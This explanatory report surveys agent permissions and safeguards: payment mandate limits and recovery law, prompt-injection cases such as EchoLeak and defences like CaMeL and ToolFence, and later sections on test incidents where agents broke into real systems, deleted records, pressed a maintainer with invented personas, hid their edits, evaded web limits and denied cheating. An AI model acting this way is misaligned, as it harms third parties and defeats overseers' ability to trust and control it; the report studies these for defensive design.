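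These perfect scores largely follow from the design, so the conditions where it fails are more informative. In 12,000 tests that killed and restarted programs at awkward moments, CapLease caused no duplicate effects as long as the receiving service recognised the reference number. Duplicates did occur with a service that didn't recognise it. CapLease also has to recognise when two differently written requests are the same action. Rules specific to each tool cut the share it missed from 13.9% to 0.9% of 324 equivalent pairs. When the researchers put a false read-only label on tools that make changes, 97.1% of 9,584 security test cases ended in an unsafe action.

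CapLease ties each allowance to one confirmation, so an agent that gets a tired user to confirm twice receives two allowances. AP2 has the same gap because it counts the budget separately for each open mandate, so two $400 mandates permit $800. A task number that stayed the same across confirmations, tokens and sub-agents would close this gap, provided the payment service tracked the total spent under that number.

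Keeping that total is still hard. FARIGATE's *What your agent platform must present for the gate to verify* describes a small vendor's AP2 checker that enforces limits on merchants, amounts and dates. The checker records budgets and repetition limits but doesn't yet enforce them, because doing so requires tracking earlier payments. EMVCo, the standards body owned by the major card networks, has proposed a shared service that could track a mandate across purchases. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* lists cumulative spending limits among the service's uses.

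### Getting the money back

Whether a victim can recover a payment depends mostly on the payment method. The table covers unauthorised payments under US law and the rules of the main payment schemes.

| Payment | Can the payer get the money back? | Usual time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Credit or debit card | Often, through a dispute with the card issuer | About 120 days under Visa and Mastercard rules |
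| Bank debit (ACH) from a consumer's account | Usually | About 60 days |
| Bank debit (ACH) from a company's account | Sometimes | Two banking days for a routine return |
| Instant bank transfer | Only if the receiving side cooperates | No guaranteed period |
| Cryptocurrency | Only if the recipient sends it back | None |

In a chargeback, the cardholder complains to the bank that issued the card, and that bank reclaims the money from the merchant's bank. The merchant can contest this with evidence. A successful chargeback moves the cardholder's loss to the merchant or a bank, so it shouldn't count as reducing the total harm.

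The delay between authorising and settling a card payment helps the cardholder only if the merchant or bank acts on a warning. When a bank authorises a payment, it reserves the money, and the merchant usually collects it later. In the meantime, the merchant can cancel a suspicious order, but the cardholder has no general right to stop the payment.

AP2 also supports cryptocurrency payments through a protocol called x402. A transfer on Ethereum, a widely used blockchain, becomes practically irreversible after about 13 minutes, but the sender cannot cancel it even before then. Some issuers of dollar-backed coins can freeze a thief's address, but this helps only if the coins are still there, and it doesn't by itself return them. Protection for such payments therefore depends almost entirely on the limits on amount and recipient.

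The law protects consumers better than companies. Under the US Truth in Lending Act, a cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use of a credit card. For debit cards and bank transfers, Regulation E sets the same $50 limit if the consumer reports the theft within two business days of learning about it. After that, the limit can rise to $500. A consumer who ignores a bank statement for more than 60 days can face further losses.

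Regulation E doesn't cover business accounts. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code governs most transfers that companies send from them. If the bank followed a commercially reasonable security procedure that the company had agreed to, the company usually bears the loss when a thief got the credential from a source the company controls. An API key copied from the agent's own server would probably meet that condition, so a business should not count on its bank to cover the loss.

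### When a permitted purchase is the wrong one

These protections cover payments that nobody authorised. An agent that buys the wrong shoes within its limits had authority to buy something, so the user is in a weaker position. Under the official commentary on Regulation E, a consumer who gives a card to a relative is fully liable for what the relative spends, even beyond the agreed amount, until the consumer tells the bank that the relative no longer has permission. The rule was written for people and organisations and doesn't clearly cover software, but it suggests that a user would have a weak claim if their agent misunderstood them.

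Contract law is another reason to set spending limits. Most US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms.

The user's case then depends largely on what the mandate permitted. If it listed only the product code for size 9 and the merchant accepted an order for size 8, the merchant skipped a check that AP2 requires, and the user has a strong case. If the mandate permitted either size, the merchant did nothing wrong. US card rules let customers dispute charges for goods that a merchant didn't deliver as agreed, but here the merchant delivered what the agent ordered.

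The user may still be able to return the shoes. Consumers in the European Union can generally withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason, but US federal law gives no general right to return online purchases. The EU rule has exceptions, including leisure events on a fixed date. In one of AP2's examples, an agent buys two concert tickets for up to $1,000 as soon as they go on sale, and a mistake there could cost the user the whole amount.

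EU payment law also allows refunds of some card payments when the user didn't approve an exact amount in advance and the charge was more than they could reasonably have expected. An open mandate meets the first condition, but a user who set a $200 maximum would struggle to argue that a $199 charge was unexpected. A high limit therefore weakens the user's case for a refund and raises the worst-case loss.

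AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats mandates and receipts as evidence for disputes but leaves resolving them to others. The evidence can show what limits the user approved and what the agent signed. It may not show whether the agent made a mistake or followed a stranger's instructions, because both purchases can carry the same valid signatures. Mastercard presents Verifiable Intent as an audit trail for disputes and says it can also help merchants decide whether to ask for confirmation before an autonomous purchase goes through.

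### Published attacks and missing loss figures

Researchers have attacked test versions of AP2 several times. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) used prompt injection against the first version, and *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) addressed the reuse of its mandates. Aviv and colleagues catalogued 48 threats to version 0.2 and rated eight of them high. They built their own test system because they found no complete public deployment.

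*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) tested whether text from a dishonest merchant could mislead AP2's sample agents. The agents ran on their default small Gemini models or the successor to those models, and three kinds of attack succeeded in 90%, 56% and 73.3% of trials. In the third, the agent chose a more expensive product than it would otherwise have bought, and every signature remained valid.

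These rates show how easily the sample agents can be misled, but they are little evidence of how well the limits work. The sample for purchases with the user present sets no limits. With a $200 maximum, a dishonest merchant could still sell the agent a $199 pair when the user wanted a $120 pair, but could not sell it a $900 one. Another attack exposed payment details before any mandate existed, so a spending limit could not have prevented it.

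None of these studies reports money that real customers lost, so they can't show how much AP2's limits reduce losses in practice. The card networks could measure this because agent tokens identify which payments agents made, and disputes over those payments pass through the networks. They could publish losses per $1,000 spent by agents, with separate figures for stolen credentials, hijacked agents and plain mistakes, although hijackings and mistakes will sometimes be hard to tell apart.

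## Hijacked agents that stay within their permissions

Spending limits do little when the loss is information instead of money. In June 2025, researchers at Aim Labs disclosed a flaw they called EchoLeak. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's emails and documents. *EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, describes how an outsider could extract internal data by sending a single email, without the recipient clicking on anything.

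Copilot read the email and followed the instructions in it. Willison (2025) explains that Copilot then looked up private data and put it in a web link leading to the attacker's server. The attack got past Microsoft's filter for injected instructions. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Aim Labs reported the flaw in January and Microsoft finished the patch in May. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reports a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw maliciously.

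The attack required no stolen credential, and Copilot stayed within its permissions, which allowed it to read mail from outside, read internal documents and put links in its answers. A credential proxy would have attached a valid credential to every request. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the general point that a valid credential can let an agent into a system without establishing which actions anyone authorised.

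An agent that may both read a secret and send data out can therefore leak that secret, however narrow the two permissions are. Narrower scope reduces the number of secrets at risk but doesn't protect the ones the agent still needs. The worst-case bound in the first section counts each action separately, so it would have missed EchoLeak almost entirely, since reading an internal document harms nobody until something sends the contents out.

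### Restricting combinations of permissions

Willison uses the name "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this idea into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
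- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate with the outside.

Meta's main example is Email-Bot, which reads incoming mail, searches the user's inbox and sends replies. A spam email could instruct it to forward private messages to a stranger. To keep out untrusted input, the user could let the bot read mail only from trusted senders. Removing all access to private data makes little sense for an inbox assistant but suits an agent that researches public websites. To restrict outgoing messages, the user could let the bot send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft.

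For email, restricting whom the agent can write to seems safest. A list of trusted senders fails if somebody steals a trusted sender's account, or if an honest sender forwards a message from a stranger. A check on the recipient's address works no matter who wrote the incoming mail.

An agent can also change its combination partway through a session. In Meta's example, an agent starts with access to the internet but not to internal systems. It can then gain access to internal systems if it permanently gives up the ability to communicate externally. What the agent read earlier may still influence it, but it cannot send the internal data outside.

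The rule takes fairly little work to write down because it applies to properties of tools. A company with five tools that read outside text, six that read private data and four that send something out would have 120 dangerous combinations of three tools, one from each group, but would need only 15 labels, one per tool, to recognise them all.

If a task needs all three properties, Meta requires human approval of the agent's actions or another reliable check. The refund agent from the first section has all three, since it reads customers' messages, uses the payment system and moves money. Approving every $40 refund by hand would defeat much of the purpose of having the agent. A company could reasonably let it run under a cap of 50 refunds instead, because the company knows the most it could lose and can afford it. That reasoning doesn't apply to an agent with access to a customer database,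 because a single leaked copy may do all the damage.

Meta acknowledges that the rule does not address an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a user may confirm a warning without reading it. Approval also works poorly for background jobs because nobody is waiting to give it. Even an agent with only A and B can give its user a false summary, and the user may act on it.

### The argument that prompt injection will persist

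Some security engineers hope that prompt injection will prove as preventable as SQL injection, an older attack in which somebody types database commands into a web form and a poorly written program runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in its December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no equivalent of the fix for SQL injection. A model predicts the next piece of text from everything in its prompt and has no built-in boundary between instructions and data. Developers can mark untrusted text or train models to give it less weight, but these methods only make an attack less likely.

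David C describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Separate capabilities could have fixed Hardy's compiler, but he sees no such fix inside a language model and thinks prompt injection may never be fully solved. Designers should therefore assume that an attacker can use the agent's tools directly, as if they had stolen its credentials, and limit the effects with ordinary software. He also passes on a simple rule that when a model processes text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. If an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool.

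The best evidence against designing permissions this way is that recent models are much harder to hijack. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on a version of AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark in which agents do office, banking, messaging and travel tasks while attackers plant instructions in some of the text they read. Without any added defence, attacks succeeded in 36.1% of runs with GPT-4.1, 1.5% with Claude Fable 5 and none of the 949 runs with GPT-5.5.

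Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating GPT-5.5 as immune, because in larger tests, attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every frontier model tested. The zero is also compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.4%. At that rate, an attacker who sent 1,000 emails could expect four successes. David C's practical advice therefore holds for now, even if his prediction proves too pessimistic.

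### How CaMeL handles one email

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published a defence called CaMeL in 2025, which limits what a model can do if it is confused. CaMeL builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an agent's work between a privileged model, which plans the work and never sees untrusted text, and a quarantined model, which reads that text but has no tools.

In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025), a user asks an agent to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. CaMeL handles the request like this:

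1. The privileged model sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program that fetches the last email, gets Bob's address from it and sends him a fixed reminder.
2. A special interpreter runs the program. It fetches the email and labels it as untrusted.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. The interpreter labels the address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
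4. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks a policy that permits sending only to trusted recipients.
5. If the address is on the user's list of known contacts, the reminder goes out. Otherwise, CaMeL can ask the user.

Suppose the email also contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Only the quarantined model reads this instruction, and neither that model nor the program can forward anything. The instruction could still make the quarantined model return the stranger's address instead of Bob's. Willison's original design had this weakness, and CaMeL's labels and policies are meant to fix it.

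The labels record where a piece of data came from and who may read it. Debenedetti and colleagues call them capabilities, but Hardy uses that word differently.

CaMeL's protection depends on both the plan and the policies. Without a policy on recipients, the reminder would go to the stranger. A policy against leaks like EchoLeak would also have to treat showing an outside link as sending data. If the program chooses between actions based on a condition, such as whether the meeting is on, an email with false information can still determine which action runs. CaMeL also doesn't correct the privileged model's own mistakes in the plan.

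### The tasks that CaMeL loses

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) uses AgentDojo to compare CaMeL with an undefended agent and with the paper's own defence, also called ToolFence. The table gives the results for two models.

| Model and defence | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-max, no defence | 66.3% | 55.2% | 21.2% |
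| Qwen3-max, CaMeL | 43.1% | 45.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-max, ToolFence | 64.3% | 62.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, no defence | 59.8% | 47.7% | 15.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, CaMeL | 37.1% | 39.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, ToolFence | 57.5% | 55.2% | 0.0% |

CaMeL stopped every attack, but with both models the agent completed over a third fewer tasks when nobody was attacking. Runs also took longer with CaMeL, averaging 81.7 seconds in a sample of 200 AgentDojo runs with Qwen3-max, compared with 10.3 with ToolFence and 6.3 with no defence.

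Other tests also found that CaMeL protects well against attacks but completes fewer tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, which completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that CaMeL was the most effective of ten defences overall, but that it reduced task completion the most on four of five models.

Researchers with competing defences ran these comparisons and had to adapt CaMeL to their own set-ups, which may have made it look worse. But Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include one of CaMeL's creators, also found that CaMeL lowered the completion rate on 112 industrial maintenance tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. These results are hard to reconcile with *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), which describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of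 an undefended agent.

For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average loss was 13.4 points. Better models probably write better plans, so the loss may keep shrinking. It is unlikely to disappear, because most failures came from committing to a plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that finds an unexpected gap in a maintenance record can decide to check another database, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already includes that step.

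Some plans also went wrong without stopping. When a sub-agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates, it returned data for similar ones, and the main program continued. The privileged model also needs the exact format of each tool's output in advance, so somebody must document it.

*AgentDyn* (2026) tests defences on tasks where the plan has to change partway through and some outside instructions are helpful. For example, a website might email a login code and tell the agent to enter it on the next page, so an agent that ignored all outside instructions could not log in. CaMeL and other defences that rely on an initial plan failed many of these tasks.

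Dividing the work between agents can also reintroduce the vulnerability CaMeL removes. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a main agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants, then asked a messaging agent to send a summary to a colleague. Each agent ran CaMeL separately. But the main agent pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted. An instruction hidden in the database therefore reached a model with permission to send email, and that model sent the applicants' data to an outsider.

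This was rare on the multi-agent version of AgentDojo. Across the five models, the average attack success rate fell from 12.9% without CaMeL to 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent. The remaining successful attacks all crossed between agents in this way. Passing outside data through a separate channel, which the receiving agent's planner cannot read, stopped them. On the maintenance tasks, this lowered scores by another 3.2 points on average, or 0.85 for the two strongest models.

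### Fixing the recipient of a payment

ToolFence lets the agent change its plan as it works and restricts the details of each action. Li and colleagues are especially concerned with attacks that use the expected tool but change one of its arguments. If a user asks an agent to pay $100 to BillPay, a rule that permits the payment tool would also permit a $100 payment to a thief.

ToolFence prevents this as follows:

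1. A separate model reads the user's request and a trusted list of tools, but no outside content. It writes a permission for one payment of $100 to BillPay.
2. The permission says where each argument may come from. ToolFence can fix the value to what the user wrote, require it to come from a particular source, or leave it to the agent.
3. When the agent proposes a payment, ordinary software compares it with the permission and reserves the single permitted use.
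4. If the recipient is different, or the agent has already made the payment, the software refuses.
5. If the agent needs a step that no permission covers, another model reviews the request and can add a permission for that step.

Li and colleagues removed parts of the system to measure what each contributes, using Llama 3.3 on a benchmark called ASB, whose attacks include false entries in an agent's stored memory. With the whole system, 5.1% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 44.3% of tasks under attack. Without the checks on arguments, 24.0% of attacks succeeded. When they instead removed the option to add permissions, the agent completed only 35.8% of tasks, fewer than the 40.1% it completed with no defence.

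In another test, permissions that named only the tool would have let through 89% of 285 unauthorised calls, while the full set of checks let through five (1.75%). The researchers added many of the calls themselves, including repeats of actions the agent had already used up, so the size of the improvement depends partly on their choice of attacks.

ToolFence did much worse on AgentLAB, a benchmark of long attacks that spread their instructions across several records. With Qwen3-max, 29.4% of these attacks succeeded, down from 76.3% without a defence. CaMeL did slightly worse, at 35.2%. Li and colleagues explain that such an attack can make a harmful step look like a necessary part of the task, so the reviewing model may approve it. Letting a model add permissions allows the agent to complete many tasks it would otherwise fail, but it makes security depend partly on a model's judgment again.

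### Hiding tools until the agent needs them

An agent cannot call a tool that the harness doesn't offer and will not run. Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026) build a defence on this in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*. An agent that only has to summarise an email doesn't need tools for sending or deleting mail, so their software leaves those tools out.

The software has a record of what each tool needs, what it produces, how risky it is and what authorisation it requires. It works out a route to the user's goal and offers the agent only the next tools on that route. It also hides a risky tool until a trusted source has provided the required authorisation, for example when the user confirms a message's recipient. Text from an email or web page must never count as authorisation.

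Iyer and Suresh Babu tested this on 182 simulated tasks. Their agent was a simple program written to follow every injected instruction that its tools allowed.

| Tools the agent could see | Tasks completed | Injected risky actions that succeeded |
|---|---:|---:|
| All of them | 100% | 100% |
| The ten that best matched the request's keywords | 100% | 100% |
| Those ready to run at that moment | 100% | 75% |
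| Those the task needed next, ignoring risk | 100% | 25% |
| Capability minimization, recommended setting | 100% | 0% |
| Capability minimization, risk penalty set too low | 89% | 0% |

The last row shows how a badly chosen setting costs tasks. The software gives each possible route a score and prefers the lowest:

**score = number of steps + λ × total risk**

A low-risk tool adds nothing to the total risk, a medium-risk tool adds 1 and a high-risk tool adds 4. The operator chooses λ, the weight given to risk, and the software picks the route with the lower score. Suppose one route to a goal uses one unauthorised high-risk tool and another uses four low-risk tools. With λ at 0.5, the risky route scores 3 and the safe one scores 4. The software picks the risky route but then does not show the tool, so the task fails. With λ at 2, the risky route scores 9 and the software picks the safe one,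 which still scores 4.

The researchers repeated the attacks with seven real language models. With each model, 25% of the attacks succeeded when the software ignored risk, and none succeeded with capability minimization, because a model can't use a tool that isn't there. This shows that the software works as intended, but not that anyone could describe a real company's tools accurately enough to use it.

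The benchmark contains questionable authorisations. It treats reading an email as approval to delete it, which would be far too permissive in a real mailbox. Once the agent has a risky tool, the software also doesn't control the arguments passed to that tool. An injected instruction could change a message's content after the user has approved it, which is the kind of attack ToolFence was built to catch.

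### Comparing the costs

| Restriction | Measured loss of completed tasks | What somebody must write | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of Two | No published measurement | Labels for each tool and a way to approve exceptions | False answers and careless approvals |
| CaMeL | 23.2 points on AgentDojo with Qwen3-max | Policies and output formats for each tool | False data that the policies accept |
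| ToolFence | 2.0 points on the same test | A trusted list of tools, their effects and their sensitive arguments | Long attacks and false data from a permitted source |
| Capability minimization | None at the recommended setting, 11 points at a poor one, in simulation | Needs, results, risk and authorisation for each tool | Misuse of a tool after authorisation |

Whether CaMeL is worth the lost tasks depends mostly on how much a successful attack would cost. As an invented example, suppose an agent handles 1,000 tasks, attackers have planted instructions in 1% of them, and each failed task costs $5 of an employee's time. With the 13.4-point loss measured for the two strongest models, CaMeL would cause 134 extra failures, costing $670. If 1.5% of attacks would otherwise succeed, as with Fable 5, CaMeL would prevent an average of 0.15 successful attacks.

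CaMeL would then pay for itself if a successful attack cost more than about $4,500. A leaked customer database could easily cost that much. CaMeL would not pay for itself on the refund agent if a cap and a hold limited the loss to $500, as in the first section. The threshold depends heavily on the attack rate, and the two measurements come from different tests. If attackers improved enough to succeed 10% of the time, the threshold would fall to $670.

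The work of writing policies is harder to measure. Each tool description in Iyer and Suresh Babu's system has six fields, so 100 tools need up to 600 entries, and somebody has to update them when a tool changes. Two people labelled the risks independently and disagreed about some, such as whether changing a calendar event is high-risk when the event might be a legal deadline. In those cases they chose the higher risk. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, says he still hasn't fully understood Amazon's permission system, and he worries about any design that expects ordinary users to think about policies.

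ToolFence reduces this work by having a model write the permissions for each task. An agent with many different jobs probably needs this, but a person still has to check the list of tools the permissions depend on.

None of these restrictions works well when the user's request depends on outside content to specify the agent's tasks. Ma and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list at some web address. The request doesn't include the tasks themselves, so no software can work out the right permissions from it. With GPT-4o-mini and no defence, fixed attacks succeeded in 87.5% of cases on requests like this, compared with at most 63.9% on more specific ones. A strict defence may stop these attacks by allowing the agent only to read the list, but then the agent can't carry out the tasks.

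A specific request can also depend on false information. If a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file and the bill is forged, ToolFence may accept the attacker's account number because it came from the file the user named. CaMeL can ask the user to confirm the account, but few people would recognise a wrong number. All five unauthorised calls that passed ToolFence's full checks came from one task of this kind, in which the user's own request said the attacker's account belonged to a new landlord.

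A human clerk could make the same mistake, and companies can use the same protection for both. The payment system can check the account against bank details already confirmed with the supplier, and hold the first payment to any new account. Neither the agent nor the author of the bill should be able to change those details.

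## When only the agent's judgment stood in the way

The protections described so far all limit the agent from outside. In several tests in 2026, agents had open internet access and few rules about using it, so the harm they did depended largely on their own choices.

### Ten runs at the AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models. In July 2026 it gave agents running seven different models a hacking exercise on simulated networks, in which they had to find a protected piece of data. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' misuse filters. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs.

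| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent proposed malicious code to a real open-source project and posed as several invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no real-world harm, but admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because people were vigilant.

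Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. AISI had not told them not to either, because it did not think models with alignment training needed that instruction. It had also misconfigured the task in some runs, which led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could not complete the task within the rules. The misconfiguration explains only part of the behaviour, because agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed.

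AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of noticing unusual traffic on 28 July, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July. It now requires a specific justification for internet access and is adding monitoring that can block an action during a run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that open internet access is no longer standard in these tests.

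### Four incidents at Anthropic

Anthropic, which develops Claude, had found similar behaviour in its own hacking tests. In July it searched roughly 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in which Claude had got into real organisations' systems. The search had missed some transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

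Unlike AISI, Anthropic had not meant to give the agents internet access. The prompts said there was none, but a mistake in an outside partner's test environment left the connection open. In September, Anthropic described what the agents did with it:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, all probably belonging to security companies that scan new packages. One machine leaked a credential, and the agent used it to open that company's live database.
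- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, in four separate runs. In one of them it downloaded user records and deleted an account.
- An unreleased research model lost contact with its target, decided that the internet around it was a replica, and broke into a stranger's system. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to give up, but a fault in Anthropic's harness blocked the command for ending the task. It tried seven more times during the run. In between, it took over a stranger's machine.

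The first three incidents involved six runs, or about one in every 23,500 runs in the July search. That low rate is only weakly reassuring, because few of those runs can have combined an open connection with a task the agent could not finish. Anthropic later simulated that combination 150 times per model. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, while the newer Opus 5 did so in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. Those rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary conditions, because the program running the simulation actively tried to provoke bad behaviour. The two newer models also did harm only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

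The research model's decision to stop may have been luck rather than good judgment. When Anthropic reran the model from that point, for up to ten actions at a time, it backed off in only 5.5% of reruns. If each stretch of ten actions gave it a fresh 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have about an even chance of stopping within 120 actions. But if whatever kept it going in one stretch also kept it going in the next, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

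### What made the agents stop

Anthropic also edited the transcripts to see what would have changed the agents' behaviour, and the results differed by model. Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real, so further proof made no difference. It acted against the company's site in about 69% of unedited reruns. A notice on the site forbidding access cut this to 23%, and most of what remained was harmless reading. An explicit note from the operator cut it to zero.

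Mythos 5 mostly ignored hints that its surroundings were real. When shown its own tool results one at a time, the model classified 79% of them as coming from real systems, but during the original run it had clearly acknowledged this for about 1% of its actions. In reruns where it was told outright that the host was on the public internet, it did not upload the package by its original route, but in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

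Rules in the conversation also quickly became less effective. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of the permitted targets was the last thing it had read, but 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. An agent that works for hours takes hundreds of turns, so a rule given only at the start may have little effect by the time it matters.

One easy improvement is to give agents a working way to quit. Anthropic reran the research model's task from around the moment its target disappeared, this time telling the model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model gave up within four turns in every rerun.

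### Forms, fees and shortened links

These incidents happened during hacking exercises, but Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases from other tests and from employees' use of Claude, some of them on US government websites. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a token or fee that protected some data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits in its own web tool. Anthropic judges the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the earlier incidents. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has nevertheless cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

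Two of these cases are difficult for permission designers. Anybody can submit a public web form, so restricting the agent's credentials would not necessarily stop it from submitting one. The relevant permission is internet access. In the case of the shortened links, the agent treated a limit as an obstacle to get around, so a weakly enforced limit still depends partly on the agent's restraint.

### Rates of cheating

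Companies choosing a model can now compare some of this behaviour. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. Across 25 scenarios, the average cheating rate ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

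A gap that large is a good reason to prefer one model over another for the same job. But 0.8% isn't a reliable estimate of the chance that an agent will misuse its permissions at work. The scenarios are designed to test for cheating, so they probably offer more temptation than most office tasks, and the real rate could be lower. It could also be higher, because agents may run for much longer at work, or may behave better when they recognise a test. The average also doesn't show where the cheating happens. Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%, which could mean that it cheats occasionally in every scenario, or that it always cheats in two of the 25 and never in the others. In the second case, a company whose work resembles those two scenarios would see much more cheating than its competitors.

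There is less evidence from real use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce. Around 2% of sessions included a severe case of the agent evading oversight, and around 2% included a severe case of it overstating its success. The study is closer to what a designer needs, but it covers only programming and doesn't measure how much damage followed.

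People disagree about whether cheating on small tasks predicts anything worse. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the view that it does. The best support comes from an experiment at Anthropic, which trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 to be more willing to cheat. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face intrusion, that version carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight ordinary Claude models did. So learning to cheat can lead to much worse behaviour, but a model deliberately trained to cheat is an extreme case. The experiment doesn't show that a model scoring 8% is more dangerous than one scoring 4%.

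Asking the agent afterwards is not a dependable check either. AISI tested five models for cheating on hacking tasks. All five cheated and most would not admit it, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

### The case for never relying on restraint

AISI concludes that good containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". The main argument for this is that nobody can measure a model's restraint well enough in advance. Anthropic's pre-release tests of Mythos 5 gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. They had never included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated. Anthropic has since added one, but testers can only try situations they think of. A network limit is much easier to check, because an engineer can try to cross it.

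An agent's restraint is also hard to assess after the fact. In July, Anthropic said its models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. By September, it had concluded that their reasoning was biased towards that belief, and that it should not have based such strong claims on the models' statements.

A company that trusts one model may not be able to trust the next version, either. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with early exercises that reward a model for accepting a legitimate obstacle. It released the version without those exercises because employees found it much more usable and its safety scores were only slightly worse. Anthropic now considers this a mistake. Its customers could hardly have known about the choice, but a spending cap would have protected them equally well with either version.

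### The case for judgment

A designer who relies entirely on limits needs every one of them to be configured correctly, but the people who set permissions also make mistakes. All four incidents at Anthropic began when the isolation failed, and from then on only the agent's judgment protected third parties. Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, but argues that Claude should still behave well when other protections fail.

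Written rules also cannot cover every situation. An agent that may submit web forms can order a catalogue or report a crime, and the two requests may be hard for software to tell apart. Nobody can list every sensitive form, and banning all forms would rule out most online errands. Opus 4.7's mistake was of this kind. Probably nobody would have thought to write a rule about a real company that happened to share a fictional one's name, but a sensible person would have stopped to ask.

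The third argument is that useful work, such as repairing unfamiliar systems, requires powerful permissions, and that stricter designs such as CaMeL leave more tasks unfinished. Companies already give human administrators such permissions and rely heavily on their judgment. The comparison is only partly fair, because administrators can lose their jobs and a company doesn't employ a thousand identical administrators.

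A designer can accept much of both arguments by assuming no restraint when working out the worst case and still choosing the most restrained model. The disagreement affects what the company should do when an agent needs permissions that could let it cause intolerable damage. On the first view, the company should not deploy the agent. On the second, it may do so if misuse is unlikely enough, so someone has to estimate how likely misuse is.

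### Multiplying the chance by the loss

The two safeguards act on different parts of the same sum:

**expected loss ≤ chance of misuse × largest loss the permissions allow**

Multiplying the chance of misuse by the most damage the permissions allow gives an upper limit on the expected loss, because most misuse won't do all of that damage. Better judgment makes misuse less likely, and tighter permissions reduce the damage it can do.

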